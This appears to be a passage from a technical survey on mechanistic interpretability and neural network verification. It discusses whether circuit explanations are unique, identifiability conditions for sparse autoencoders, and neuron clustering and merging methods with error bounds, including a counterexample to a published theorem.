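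A weaker form of invariance is still reasonable. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doubles its activation but leaves the signal it sends to the rest of the network unchanged. An interpretation should remain valid after this change, with at most an adjustment to α and γ. Whether a network has only one correct explanation depends on which other differences count as changes in units of measurement.

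## Whether a network has only one correct explanation

Shapley's theorem and the four characterisations of integrated gradients each single out one method. The counterpart for mechanistic interpretations would be a proof that only one explanation of a given network meets the stated criteria. Similarly, statisticians call a model's parameters identifiable if only one setting fits the distribution of the data. In the model y = abx, data can determine the product ab but not a and b separately, since a = 2 and b = 3 give the same outputs as a = 1 and b = 6.

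Identifiability usually allows for some equivalences. In this model, a and b are identifiable up to multiplying one and dividing the other by the same number. Similar changes include rescaling a ReLU neuron, reordering the neurons in a layer, and swapping the labels 0 and 1 of an intermediate value. An explanation is identifiable if every other explanation that meets the criteria differs from it only by such changes.

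### Listing every explanation of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looks for incompatible explanations of the same network. It counts two explanations as incompatible if they give different algorithms for the same behaviour, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Its main example is a network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output.

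They searched in two ways, matching the two main strategies in mechanistic interpretability. One is to find the circuit first. They ran every subgraph as its own network and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then went through each circuit's neurons layer by layer, looking for thresholds that turn a neuron's activation into the output of a logic gate applied to the neurons before it.

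The other strategy was to start with algorithms, in this case logical formulas for XOR, and search for groups of neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values. An assignment of values to neuron groups passed if the network and the formula gave the same output under every interchange intervention.

Neither strategy gave a unique answer in either of two XOR networks of this size:

| | Main example | Second network |
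|---|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR | 85 | 59 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Formulas that fit | 2 of 2 tested | 4 of 56 tested |
| Placements of those formulas | 159 | 12 |

Méloux and colleagues then varied the network's size and the gate it computed. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the counts, but only up to four gates.

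Nobody can list all the circuits of a large network, but researchers can show that there are many. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Any circuit that works in the earlier layers can continue into any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if it has any.

### One circuit with 24 interpretations

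These counts are easier to judge from a single case. One of the 59 circuits in the second network has two neurons in the first hidden layer (P and Q) and two in the next (R and S). The thresholds that Méloux and colleagues report imply these ranges of activation:

| Neuron | Both inputs are 1 | Exactly one is 1 | Neither is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Below −0.003 | −0.003 to 0.321 | Above 0.321 |
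| Q | Below 0.230 | 0.230 to 0.693 | Above 0.693 |
| R | Above 0.397 | Below 0.151 | 0.151 to 0.397 |
| S | Below 0.777 | Above 0.987 | 0.777 to 0.987 |

P computes "not both" with a threshold of −0.003 and "neither" with a threshold of 0.321. Q has the same two options, and the circuit has valid interpretations with P as "not both" and Q as "neither", and with the two swapped. In one interpretation of the first kind, R computes "if P, then Q" and the output is the opposite of R. At the input (1, 0), P is 1 and Q is 0, so R is 0 and the output is 1, which is correct.

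The circuit has 24 interpretations, but they use only six combinations of thresholds. Each combination comes with four sets of gates, which differ only for values that never occur together on a real input. For example, when P is "not both" and Q is "neither", S could be "P or Q" or just "P", because Q is never 1 while P is 0. Patching could decide between these two, since running the network on (1, 1) with Q's activation from (0, 0) gives P = 0 and Q = 1.

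The six combinations of thresholds exist because the method puts two labels on activations that have three levels. With the labels "both", "one" and "neither", an analyst would not have to choose between the combinations. The count of 59 circuits is also less striking than it looks, because some of the circuits are nested inside others and one is the whole network.

Even so, more than one explanation passes the causal test. Of the four formulas that passed in this network, the simplest is "at least one, and not both", and another is the same formula with the intermediate labels swapped. In all 12 placements, Q detects whether both inputs are 1. This agrees with half of the 24 interpretations and counts against the rest, although the causal test used the full network rather than the circuit alone. But "at least one" can be placed either in P or in a third neuron outside the circuit and still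 pass the test.

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler explanations, as measured by sparsity, did not narrow the candidates to one. They also question whether a single extra neuron is enough reason to reject an explanation in favor of an entirely different one.

### Alignment maps that fit anything

In the XOR network, a simple threshold translates each activation into a symbol. More flexible translations make the problem much worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied causal abstraction with alignment maps, invertible functions that re-encode a layer's activations before the analyst assigns them to the algorithm's variables. They proved that if any such function is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

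- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

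The theorem covers interventions that use values arising from real inputs, as interchange interventions do. Roughly, it holds because each input produces distinct activations, so a flexible map can work like a lookup table and assign them whatever values the algorithm would have at that step. Since the network can reach every output, the map can also turn each altered state back into activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts.

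The conditions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues prove that a randomly initialised transformer with unlimited numerical precision almost surely meets the second. The third can fail in theory, but they argue that it seems to hold in practice.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, since the theorem proves that they exist but not that anyone can find them. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, and a task in which the model reads about one person giving something to another and has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the two names appear and then picks the right one. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched even randomly initialised models almost perfectly, although these models can't do the task and so don't meet the theorem's last condition.

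The accuracy of linear maps, by contrast, rose roughly in line with the largest model's own accuracy as that model learned the task. Flexible maps also failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the maps' training data. Sutter and colleagues therefore think generalisation can help tell a real account of a network from a memorised one. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe the network encodes the relevant variables linearly, but they know of no principled way to choose a map otherwise.

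Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but dispute what follows from it. Their example uses the task from the previous section, which asks whether two pairs of shapes both match or both differ. Suppose a network computes whether the first pair matches, and computes the final answer directly from all four shapes, with no separate step for the second pair. The second pair matches exactly when the first result and the final answer agree, so an analyst can still define a variable for the second pair and claim that the network compares the results for the two pairs.

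Geiger and colleagues accept this as an implementation of the algorithm, because the translation shows how to control the network in the algorithm's terms, but they do not think it explains much. If the network itself has a step that detects whether two things are the same, one would expect it to judge whether two arrows are the same once it can tell "up" from "down". A variable that exists only in the analyst's translation supports no such prediction. Explanations that predict behaviour on new inputs therefore require limits on which translations are allowed, and the right limits may depend on the system and the task.

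This is a good reason to restrict the maps, but restricting them doesn't make the explanation unique. The rival placements in the XOR network needed only a threshold on a single neuron. Linear maps can also be too restrictive, because some small recurrent networks store sequences in a form that no linear map can separate. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model.

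### Different circuits in the same language model

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) present evidence suggesting that circuits in language models can differ a lot without describing different mechanisms. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token appears in the training data, and added a mixed sample as a control. For each of the five conditions, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models, giving 75 circuits. Their extraction method, ACDC, repeatedly removes the connections that affect the output least.

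Circuits from different bands had different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. Yet the model seems to copy rare and common words in the same way, though someone who compared only the diagrams would conclude otherwise. Connections found in only one band also helped on the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between bands also showed that the internal representations were interchangeable. Even repeated extractions from the same band differed, which suggests that the method picks one of many equally good subgraphs each time.

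A failure to find differences is convincing only if the tests can detect them. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained six small transformers that used different components for two rules, and their tests detected the difference. On the copying task, the smallest advantage the tests could reliably detect was about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers did not look for differences between token positions or between features within a component.

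The result depends on how researchers test a circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including those the method had removed. This raised the measured accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, asked whether a task's circuit is consistent across examples and specific to the task. They studied six tasks in five language models at two levels of detail. The coarse units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the blocks of neurons between attention layers), and the fine units were the individual neurons in those blocks. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of the examples.

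They scored units in two ways that descend from the attribution methods described earlier. EAP-IG uses integrated gradients and RelP uses layer-wise relevance propagation. The results for the two methods were:

| Measure | Components (EAP-IG, RelP) | Neurons (EAP-IG, RelP) |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points, 5.4 points | 29.4 points, 26.8 points |

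Component circuits are therefore consistent across examples but not specific to a task, since removing the circuit for one task damages another task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. Neuron circuits are task-specific but vary across examples. There were exceptions at both levels. Removing the neuron circuit for the recipient-naming task left accuracy on that task unchanged, and the components found only in the addition circuit mattered much more for addition than for other tasks.

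The overlap between circuits also depends heavily on the scoring method. Li and Subramani measured overlap by dividing the number of units that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. For components, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A diagram from one method is therefore weak evidence about which components belong to a task. The low overlap doesn't prove that the two methods found different mechanisms, however, since the copying experiments show that low overlap can be harmless.

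### Conditions that make the answer unique

Identifiability theorems do exist for some ways of describing a network's activations, but they assume more about what produced the data. A classic example is from independent component analysis, a method for recovering hidden variables from measurements that mix them. Suppose the measurements are x = As, where s is a list of the hidden variables and A is an invertible matrix. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that the distribution of x determines A, up to the order and scale of its columns, if the hidden variables are independent and at most one has a normal distribution.

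The condition about normal distributions is necessary. If two independent variables both have the standard normal distribution, rotating them by any angle gives two new variables that are also independent and standard normal, so we cannot tell from the data which pair is the original.

Linearity is just as important. If the mixing can be any smooth invertible function of two hidden variables, we can replace the first measurement by its percentile, and the second by its percentile among cases with the same first measurement. The two new variables are always independent, whatever the hidden ones were. So independence cannot identify the hidden variables without a restriction on the mixing, just as unrestricted alignment maps cannot identify an algorithm. Extra information, such as a known grouping of the measurements, can help, but Méloux and colleagues caution that such strong constraints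 might not be realistic for neural networks.

Comon's conditions do not fit language models well either. His theorem assumes as many hidden variables as measurements, whereas interpretability researchers think networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The features are also unlikely to be independent, since a text that mentions Paris is more likely than most to mention France.

Sparse dictionaries drop both assumptions and require instead that only a few features be active at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such a dictionary by reconstructing another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The underlying model is x = Dz, where x is the activation vector, the columns of D are the feature directions, scaled to length 1, and the entries of z measure how active each feature is. The mutual coherence μ is the largest absolute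 inner product between two different columns of D. If D is known and z has fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) nonzero entries, then every other z that gives the same x has more nonzero entries.

With μ = 0.1, for example, this covers up to five active features. If two different lists of five features gave the same activations, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most ten columns of D that equals zero, with coefficients that are not all zero. This is impossible because any ten columns of D are linearly independent when the coherence is 0.1.

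In practice D is unknown too. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that a sparse autoencoder can recover the feature directions themselves if the features are extremely sparse, the autoencoder has enough units, and no two feature directions have a positive inner product. In the limit of extreme sparsity, the best solution is then unique, apart from the order of the units and any unused ones.

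"Extremely sparse" means that almost every input with any active feature has exactly one. Suppose there are 1,000 independent features. If each is active on one input in 100,000, then 99.5% of the inputs with an active feature have only one. If each is active on one input in 1,000, the figure is about 58%. The condition on inner products is also strict, because at most 2d directions can satisfy it in a d-dimensional space, and researchers often train autoencoders with many more than 2d units.

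A theorem in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) identifies the smallest set of features that fits the data, even when the number of features is not known in advance. It assumes, among other things, that no data point contains more than a fixed number of features and that there are at least as many data points as features.

Whether trained networks meet such conditions is largely unknown. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that it is poorly understood whether sparse autoencoders learn dictionaries with the properties, such as low coherence, that would make z unique. It adds that the usual, nearly linear encoder is probably too simple to find the right z even with a known dictionary. Researchers can calculate a dictionary's coherence, so this condition could become a certificate for a particular autoencoder.

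Even if we identified the features, we would still not know which algorithm uses them. Li and Subramani built circuits from sparse autoencoder features in one model, Gemma 2 2B. These circuits were about as specific as circuits built from neurons and only slightly more consistent.

### Whether several explanations do any harm

Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation doesn't need to be unique as long as it predicts and helps control behaviour. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

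This view is correct for predicting outputs on familiar inputs. If two programs each match a network on all but 1% of a distribution, they disagree with each other on at most 2% of it. Anyone who only needs the network's outputs on that distribution can use either program.

The argument is weaker for other purposes. The 2% bound does not cover inputs from a different distribution, and Geiger and colleagues point out that people usually want explanations for new situations, including how the network will behave after further training. Someone editing the XOR network would also need to know which neuron to change. And if an auditor asks whether a credit model infers applicants' ethnicity at an intermediate step, two explanations with the same outputs could lead to opposite answers.

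One cautious response is to rely only on what all the acceptable explanations have in common. In all 12 placements for the second XOR network, the first hidden layer computes whether both inputs are 1 and whether at least one is. For language models, Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly recommend extracting a circuit several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. The resulting circuit is more stable, but the runs only sample the acceptable explanations. Méloux and colleagues had to leave out the densest circuits even for networks with at most five neurons per hidden layer, because there were too many to list.

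## Clustering neurons: from a description to an error bound

A network has so many candidate circuits partly because every neuron counts as a separate part. Grouping the neurons leaves fewer parts to explain, and some groupings also come with a bound on the simpler description's error. Researchers use "clustering" for several procedures, which support very different proofs. They may divide a network where its connections are weak, merge neurons with similar activations, or group inputs that activate the same neurons.

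### Dividing the weight graph

Filan and colleagues measure clusterability on a graph of neurons, linked by the absolute values of their weights. A neuron's degree is the total strength of its links, and the volume of a group, vol(X), is the sum of its neurons' degrees. If W(X, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave the group X, the normalized cut of a division into groups X₁ to Xₖ is

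n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest)/vol(Xₖ)

The n-cut divided by k is the share of a group's link strength that leads out of the group, averaged over the groups. A low n-cut therefore means the groups are well separated.

For example, suppose a network is a chain of one input, two ReLU neurons and one output, with all weights equal to 1. Cutting the chain in the middle breaks one link of weight 1. Each half has a volume of 1 + 2 = 3, so the n-cut is 1/3 + 1/3, or about 0.67.

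Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so Filan and colleagues approximate it with spectral clustering. Let A be the matrix of link strengths and D the diagonal matrix of degrees. The eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A) with the k smallest eigenvalues give each neuron k coordinates, and strongly linked neurons tend to get similar ones. The k-means algorithm, which sorts points into k groups around k centres, then divides the neurons by their coordinates. Filan and colleagues used 12 groups and compared each network with copies in which they had shuffled the weights within each layer:

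| Network and training | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 10.02 | 10.17 |
| The same with dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| The same with an L1 penalty and pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 |
| Small convolutional, handwritten digits, pruning | 10.46 | 10.03 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 7.80 | 8.21 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | 4.13 | 4.19 |
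| Fully connected, random images and labels, pruning | 8.75 | 9.15 |

(Dropout switches off random neurons during training, pruning here removes 90% of the weights, and an L1 penalty pushes weights towards zero.)

Some of these differences are reliable but small. In ResNet-50, about 34.4% of an average group's link strength leaves the group, compared with 34.9% in the shuffled copies. The share is 70% even in the digit networks trained with dropout and pruning, so the groups are far from separate modules. The result also depends on the training method, since a network trained with an L1 penalty is much harder to divide than its shuffled copies.

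The last row of the table gives a reason not to assume that the groups have distinct functions. These networks memorized 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels, a task with no meaningful parts, yet all ten divided better than every shuffled copy. Networks that were trained on 60,000 such images and failed to learn them did not. Clusterability therefore seems to develop when a network learns something, whether or not what it learns is meaningful.

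There is also some evidence that a task's structure matters. Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of two digits side by side. In one version, the digits differed and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could process each half of the image separately. In the other, the digits were the same and the network only had to name the digit. Before pruning, all five adding networks divided into clusters better than every shuffled copy, but only two of the five naming networks did.

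Designers can make a network more clusterable. Before training, Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, then multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. After training and pruning, the digit networks had an n-cut of 5.75 instead of 8.88 and a test accuracy of 98.3% instead of 98.4%. The method worked much less well for convolutional networks. Because the tags were random, any function the groups have must come from training.

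They also penalized the graph's eigenvalues during training. In a small digit network with pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51 and test accuracy from 93.4% to 89.6%. Without pruning, the penalized networks had an average n-cut of 8.93 and their shuffled copies 8.14, so the penalty had changed the sizes of the weights more than their arrangement.

### What the graph proves

The penalty works because the eigenvalues limit how good any division can be. Let h be the smallest ratio of the link strength between two parts of the graph to the volume of the smaller part, and let λ₂ be the second-smallest eigenvalue. Then λ₂/2 ≤ h ≤ √(2λ₂), by Cheeger's inequality. For the chain, λ₂ is 0.5, so h must lie between 0.25 and 1. Its actual value is 1/3. Similar bounds hold for more than two groups, and no division into k groups can have an n-cut below the sum of the k smallest eigenvalues.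 Anyone can therefore use the eigenvalues to certify that a particular network has no good division, without checking every division.

These theorems are about the graph, and the same function can have many graphs, because rescaling a ReLU neuron changes its weights but not the network's outputs. If we multiply the incoming weight of the chain's first hidden neuron by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the three weights become 10, 0.1 and 1. The middle cut now breaks a link of weight 0.1 between halves with volumes 20.1 and 2.1, so the n-cut falls from 0.67 to 0.05. The graph looks almost perfectly modular, but the second half still gets all its input from the first. A larger factor brings the n-cut as close to zero as we like.

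Filan and colleagues recognized that a network could lower their penalty in this way without becoming more modular. After each training step, they therefore rescale every hidden neuron so that the vector of its incoming weights and bias has length √2. All rescaled versions of the chain then have the same graph. The choice of length is a convention, but it affects the result. The n-cut of the chain's middle is 0.92 with length √2 and 0.67 with length 1. They describe this correction only for the penalty, not for the measurements on ordinary networks. Comparing with shuffled copies helps somewhat because the copies contain the same weights, but shuffling also scatters any large weights that rescaling has concentrated on one neuron.

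Whether a group of neurons has a function is a separate question. Hod, Filan and colleagues studied it experimentally in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). A network is locally specialized if its parts perform comprehensible sub-tasks. Judging what is comprehensible would take a person, so they measured importance and coherence as substitutes. A group is important if switching it off makes the network perform worse (a lesion test). It is coherent if its neurons respond to some shared feature of the input. They examined coherence partly with feature visualization, which constructs images that strongly activate chosen neurons.

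They split each cluster by layer and compared every resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. The clusters contained more highly important groups than chance would predict, though the average cluster was not always more important than a random group. The clusters were also reliably more coherent, except when the feature was the class label. This held even for some clusters based only on weights, so weak connections carry some information about function.

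With only 19 comparisons, a group has a 5% chance of beating all of them by luck, so Hod and colleagues combined the results for all groups in a network. Their tests can show that a clustering method tends to find unusual groups, but they can't confirm that any particular group is unusual, let alone show what it does.

### Merging neurons that behave alike

A group of neurons with similar activations is easier to prove things about, because one neuron can stand in for the whole group. Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAbstract*, used this idea to make networks small enough for a verifier. Their method goes through the hidden layers in order:

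1. Run the network on N chosen inputs and list each neuron's N activations.
2. Use k-means to group neurons with similar lists.
3. In each group, keep the neuron closest to the group's centre and delete the others.
4. Add the outgoing weights of the deleted neurons to those of the neuron that remains.

Suppose two neurons have activations of 2.0 and 2.1 on some input, and their weights to a neuron in the next layer are 3 and −1. Together they contribute 3 · 2.0 − 1 · 2.1 = 3.9. If we delete the second neuron and add its weight to the first neuron's, the first contributes (3 − 1) · 2.0 = 4.0. The error is 0.1, which is the difference between the activations times the absolute value of the deleted neuron's weight.

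If the activations are equal on all N inputs, merging doesn't change the outputs on those inputs. In the earlier example, the neuron ReLU(x₁) was split into two copies with outgoing weights of 2 and −1. Conductance gave the copies opposite scores, but merging them restores the original neuron with an outgoing weight of 1.

Ashok and colleagues searched for the smallest number of groups in each layer that kept accuracy above a threshold. They tested the method on networks that classify handwritten digits, allowing accuracy to fall by at most one percentage point. In networks with six hidden layers, they could remove 5.7% of the neurons when each layer had 50, 13.3% when it had 100, 39.9% when it had 300 and 61.7% when it had 1,000. Wide networks seem to contain many near-duplicates, especially in later layers. In networks with 50 to 500 neurons per layer, the last three layers all shrank to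 about 30 neurons.

Smaller networks are quicker to verify. On the widest network, the verifier DeepPoly ran out of time after an hour, but it finished on the merged version in less than 21 minutes. An engineer who replaces the original network with the merged one needs no further argument, because the proof is about the network in use. But someone who wants to explain the original network needs a bound on the difference between the two.

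### Why the bound needs absolute values

Ashok and colleagues bound this difference layer by layer. Let e be the list of errors in one layer's activations on some input, W the matrix of weights to the next layer, and ε the list of distances between the next layer's neurons and their representatives. They prove in their first theorem that the error in each neuron of the next layer is at most the corresponding entry of |We| + ε.

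This is correct for one step, because ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers. But the result gives only an upper limit on the size of each error, without its sign. Suppose two neurons each have an error of at most 0.1, and their weights to the next neuron are 1 and −1. If we put 0.1 in the formula for both, the errors cancel. But if the errors are 0.1 and −0.1, their weighted sum is 0.2. Repeating the step safely therefore requires the absolute value of every weight, so the bound on the next layer's error becomes |W| · |e| + ε.

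The second theorem, which also allows for a shift δ in the input, is false as printed. It bounds the change in output by the absolute value of the product of all the weight matrices and δ, plus the error from merging. A network with hidden neurons z₁ = ReLU(x) and z₂ = ReLU(x − 1) and output ReLU(z₁ − z₂) is a counterexample. If we merge nothing, the error from merging is zero. The product of the weight matrices is 1 · 1 + (−1) · 1 = 0, so the theorem implies that shifting x cannot change the output. But moving x from 0 to 1 raises z₁ from 0 to 1 and leaves z₂ at 0, so the output rises from 0 to 1.

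The proof in the appendix does not fix this. It uses a lemma that limits how far a neuron's activation can rise, and applies it again in later layers. In the example, both hidden neurons can rise by at most 1. The second doesn't rise at all, and because its outgoing weight is negative, the output is higher than the product of the weights predicts. The proof also assumes that ReLU(x) ≤ x, which is false for every negative x.

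With absolute values in each layer, the bound is (1 · 1 + 1 · 1) · 1 = 2, which covers the true change of 1. Taking the absolute value only after multiplying the matrices would give a bound of 0, because the weights cancel during the multiplication. That cancellation is valid in a linear network, but in a ReLU network some neurons may be off, and their effects then don't reach the output to cancel the others.

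The correction makes the error bound much weaker in deep networks. If every neuron has 100 incoming weights of size 0.1, the bound can grow tenfold in each layer and a millionfold over six layers, even if the actual errors mostly cancel.

### Transferring a proof to the original network

Ashok and colleagues also considered their simple bound too coarse for most purposes, so they proposed a way to transfer DeepPoly's results. DeepPoly computes lower and upper limits on every neuron's activation over a region of inputs. If the lower limit for one class's score is above the upper limit for every other class, the classification is the same throughout the region. Ashok and colleagues run DeepPoly on the merged network, widen the limits by ε to allow for merging, and check whether the result still holds.

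This treats positive and negative weights separately, which avoids the mistake about shifts. But the method computes ε from only the N chosen inputs, then uses it to bound the output over an entire region. For example, let the network be ReLU(x) + ReLU(10x) and the only chosen input be x = 0. Both neurons are 0 there, so ε = 0 and the merged network is 2 ReLU(x). For x between −1 and 1, the merged network's output is at most 2, so the method gives the same bound for the original network, whose output reaches 11 at x = 1.

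A further problem arises when the merged neurons have outgoing weights of opposite signs. The method multiplies ε by the sum of these weights, so if they are 1 and −1, the allowance for merging is zero, although the difference between the two neurons still affects the next layer in full.

We can fix both problems by finding the largest difference between each deleted neuron and its representative over the whole region, then multiplying it by the size of the deleted neuron's weight. In the example with ReLU(10x), the difference is at most 9 and the deleted neuron's weight is 1, so the original output is at most 2 + 9 = 11. Finding these differences takes more work than running the network on N inputs, but a verifier can bound them.

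In the experiments, most robustness results transferred only when a small share of the neurons was removed by merging. DeepPoly took 48 minutes to show that a network with six layers of 300 neurons was robust to small changes in 197 of 200 images. With 14.7% of the neurons removed, the whole procedure took 36 minutes and transferred the result for 195 images. It transferred the result for 63 images with 18.1% removed and for none with 19.4% removed, although DeepPoly could still show that this last merged network was robust for 196. Because ε came from data points, the transferred results would count as proofs only if they also held under the stricter allowance, which is usually larger.

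### Merging by sign

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) constructs a smaller network whose output is at least as large as the original's on every input. If the smaller network's output stays below a limit c on a set of inputs, so does the original's. The method does not measure the difference between the two networks.

Not every pair of neurons can be merged in this way, because an error that raises one neuron's activation may lower the output. Elboher and colleagues therefore sort the neurons into four classes. They first replace each neuron with two copies, one that keeps the positive outgoing weights and one that keeps the negative ones. They then work backwards from the output, splitting each copy again if necessary, so that raising a neuron's activation either always pushes the output up or always pushes it down. The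 splitting leaves the network's function unchanged and makes the network at most four times as large. They merge only neurons of the same class in the same layer, so merging as many as possible leaves four neurons per hidden layer.

In the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(10x), both neurons have positive outgoing weights, so both push the output up. A safe replacement is a single neuron that is always at least as active as either of them, such as ReLU(10x), with their combined weight of 2. The result, 2 ReLU(10x), is never below the original. For x between −1 and 1, it gives an upper limit of 20, while the true maximum is 11. This limit is loose but correct, unlike the limit of 2, and finding it doesn't require choosing any data points.

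A loose network may violate a limit that the original respects. When the verifier finds an input that causes such a violation, Elboher and colleagues try it on the original. If the original violates the limit too, the property is false. Otherwise they use the input to choose which merged neurons to split again, then repeat the check. On networks from ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions, this was significantly faster in most cases than verifying the original directly, and a small network was often enough to decide whether the property held. Ashok and colleagues point out that these networks have only about 300 neurons and five inputs, and that the computation the method needs grows exponentially with the number of outputs. Their own method handles thousands of neurons, but without the same guarantee on inputs outside the data.

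### Grouping inputs by the neurons they switch on

Global attribution mapping groups inputs by their attributions. Another way, for a ReLU network, is to group them by which neurons are on (above zero) and which are off. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) look for on/off patterns that guarantee a certain output. They aim to prove that every input with a pattern σ has a property P, such as "the predicted class is 1".

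Their example network has two inputs and a first hidden layer with the neurons ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The first neuron is on and the second is off exactly when x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, which describes a wedge of the plane. In this wedge, the rest of the network gives class 1 a score of (x₁ − x₂)/2 and class 2 the negative of that score. The network therefore predicts class 1 at every point of the wedge, including points far from any data.

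This works in general because a ReLU neuron is a linear function while it is on and zero while it is off. If a pattern fixes every neuron in the first few layers as on or off, each neuron adds one linear inequality that the inputs must satisfy. The inputs with that pattern then form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the region. Gopinath and colleagues call such a pattern an input property if it guarantees the desired output.

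In a large network, the region defined by a pattern that fixes all the neurons may contain only a single image and a few near-copies. Gopinath and colleagues therefore also use patterns in just one inner layer. One such pattern can cover many separate regions of the input space. To find these patterns, they train a decision tree to predict the network's output from the on/off states of that layer's neurons. Every path through the tree that leads to only one output becomes a candidate rule, which a verifier then tries to prove. If the verifier finds a counterexample, they make the pattern stricter and try again.

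They applied this to one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. A pattern in the fifth layer held for 109,417 of 384,221 known inputs, and the network advised "clear of conflict" for all of them. After making it stricter twice, they proved a rule based on the pattern within five minutes. They also derived 3,600 convex input patterns from the same group and proved each one in about a minute.

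Patterns can also divide a difficult proof into easier steps. To show that all inputs in a region A lead to the advice "clear of conflict", one can prove that every input in A produces pattern σ in the fifth layer, and that σ always leads to this advice. Gopinath and colleagues verified one such claim directly in 31 minutes, while the two steps together took seven minutes. For the two-step proof, they first had to make σ stricter, so that it fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. For another claim, direct verification did not finish in 12 hours. No single pattern covered its region, so they divided the region into many parts and checked them in parallel. The slowest part took two hours and ten minutes.

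Some of these rules are readable because the inputs are familiar quantities such as distance, angle and speed. For one combination of distance and angles, the analysis showed that the speeds of the drone and the other aircraft did not affect a pattern associated with "clear of conflict". Experts on the system confirmed that this property was valid and said they had not known about it. Rules for image classifiers are harder to read because a region described by 784 pixel values means little to a person, so Gopinath and colleagues drew sample images from the regions. Images from one input pattern looked alike, while images with the same inner-layer pattern showed the same digit in different handwriting.

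*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turned the method into a tool that also accepts rules with thresholds other than zero. In a network that classifies digits, one rule for the digit 5 applied to 4,332 training images, and a verifier proved it in 15 seconds. However, the rule is about the last layer, which has one neuron per digit, and it mostly requires a high value for neuron 5 and limits the values of the others, so we learn little from it about how the network recognizes a 5. A rule for the digit 2 in the previous layer was harder to prove. After 20 minutes, the verifier had ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on the remaining three.

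The tool's proof also applies to fewer images than the rule does. The tool takes the training images that satisfy the rule and records the lowest and highest value of each pixel and of each neuron in the chosen layer. The proof covers only images within all these limits, so a 5 that satisfies the rule but has one pixel outside its range isn't covered.

Without a proof, such rules can fail badly on new data. *Prophecy* also tried to predict when CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, would confuse cars and trucks. The study used 497 images, with 263,168 activations for each, training the decision tree on some and testing the rules on the rest. The best rule for a correct classification was right every time on the training images, but only 67% of the time on new ones. For a rule that predicted mistakes, the figure fell from 100% to 36%. With so many activations and so few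 images, a tree can easily find thresholds that separate the training images by chance. *Prophecy* reported tests of these rules, but no proofs.

A tested but unproved rule is enough for some purposes. In the 2019 experiments, a rule that was right at least 98% of the time on separate images could replace the later layers of a digit classifier whenever it applied. This cut running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%.

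### Proofs that don't depend on what a group means

None of these proofs requires knowing what a group of neurons does. A bound on merging depends on the differences between activations and the sizes of weights. Elboher and colleagues' method uses only the direction in which a neuron pushes the output, and a proof about an activation pattern depends only on the on/off states. Calling a merged group a "loop detector" doesn't change the bound, even if the name is wrong. The name is a further claim about the network and must be tested separately, for example by comparing the group's activations with the presence of loops in the image.

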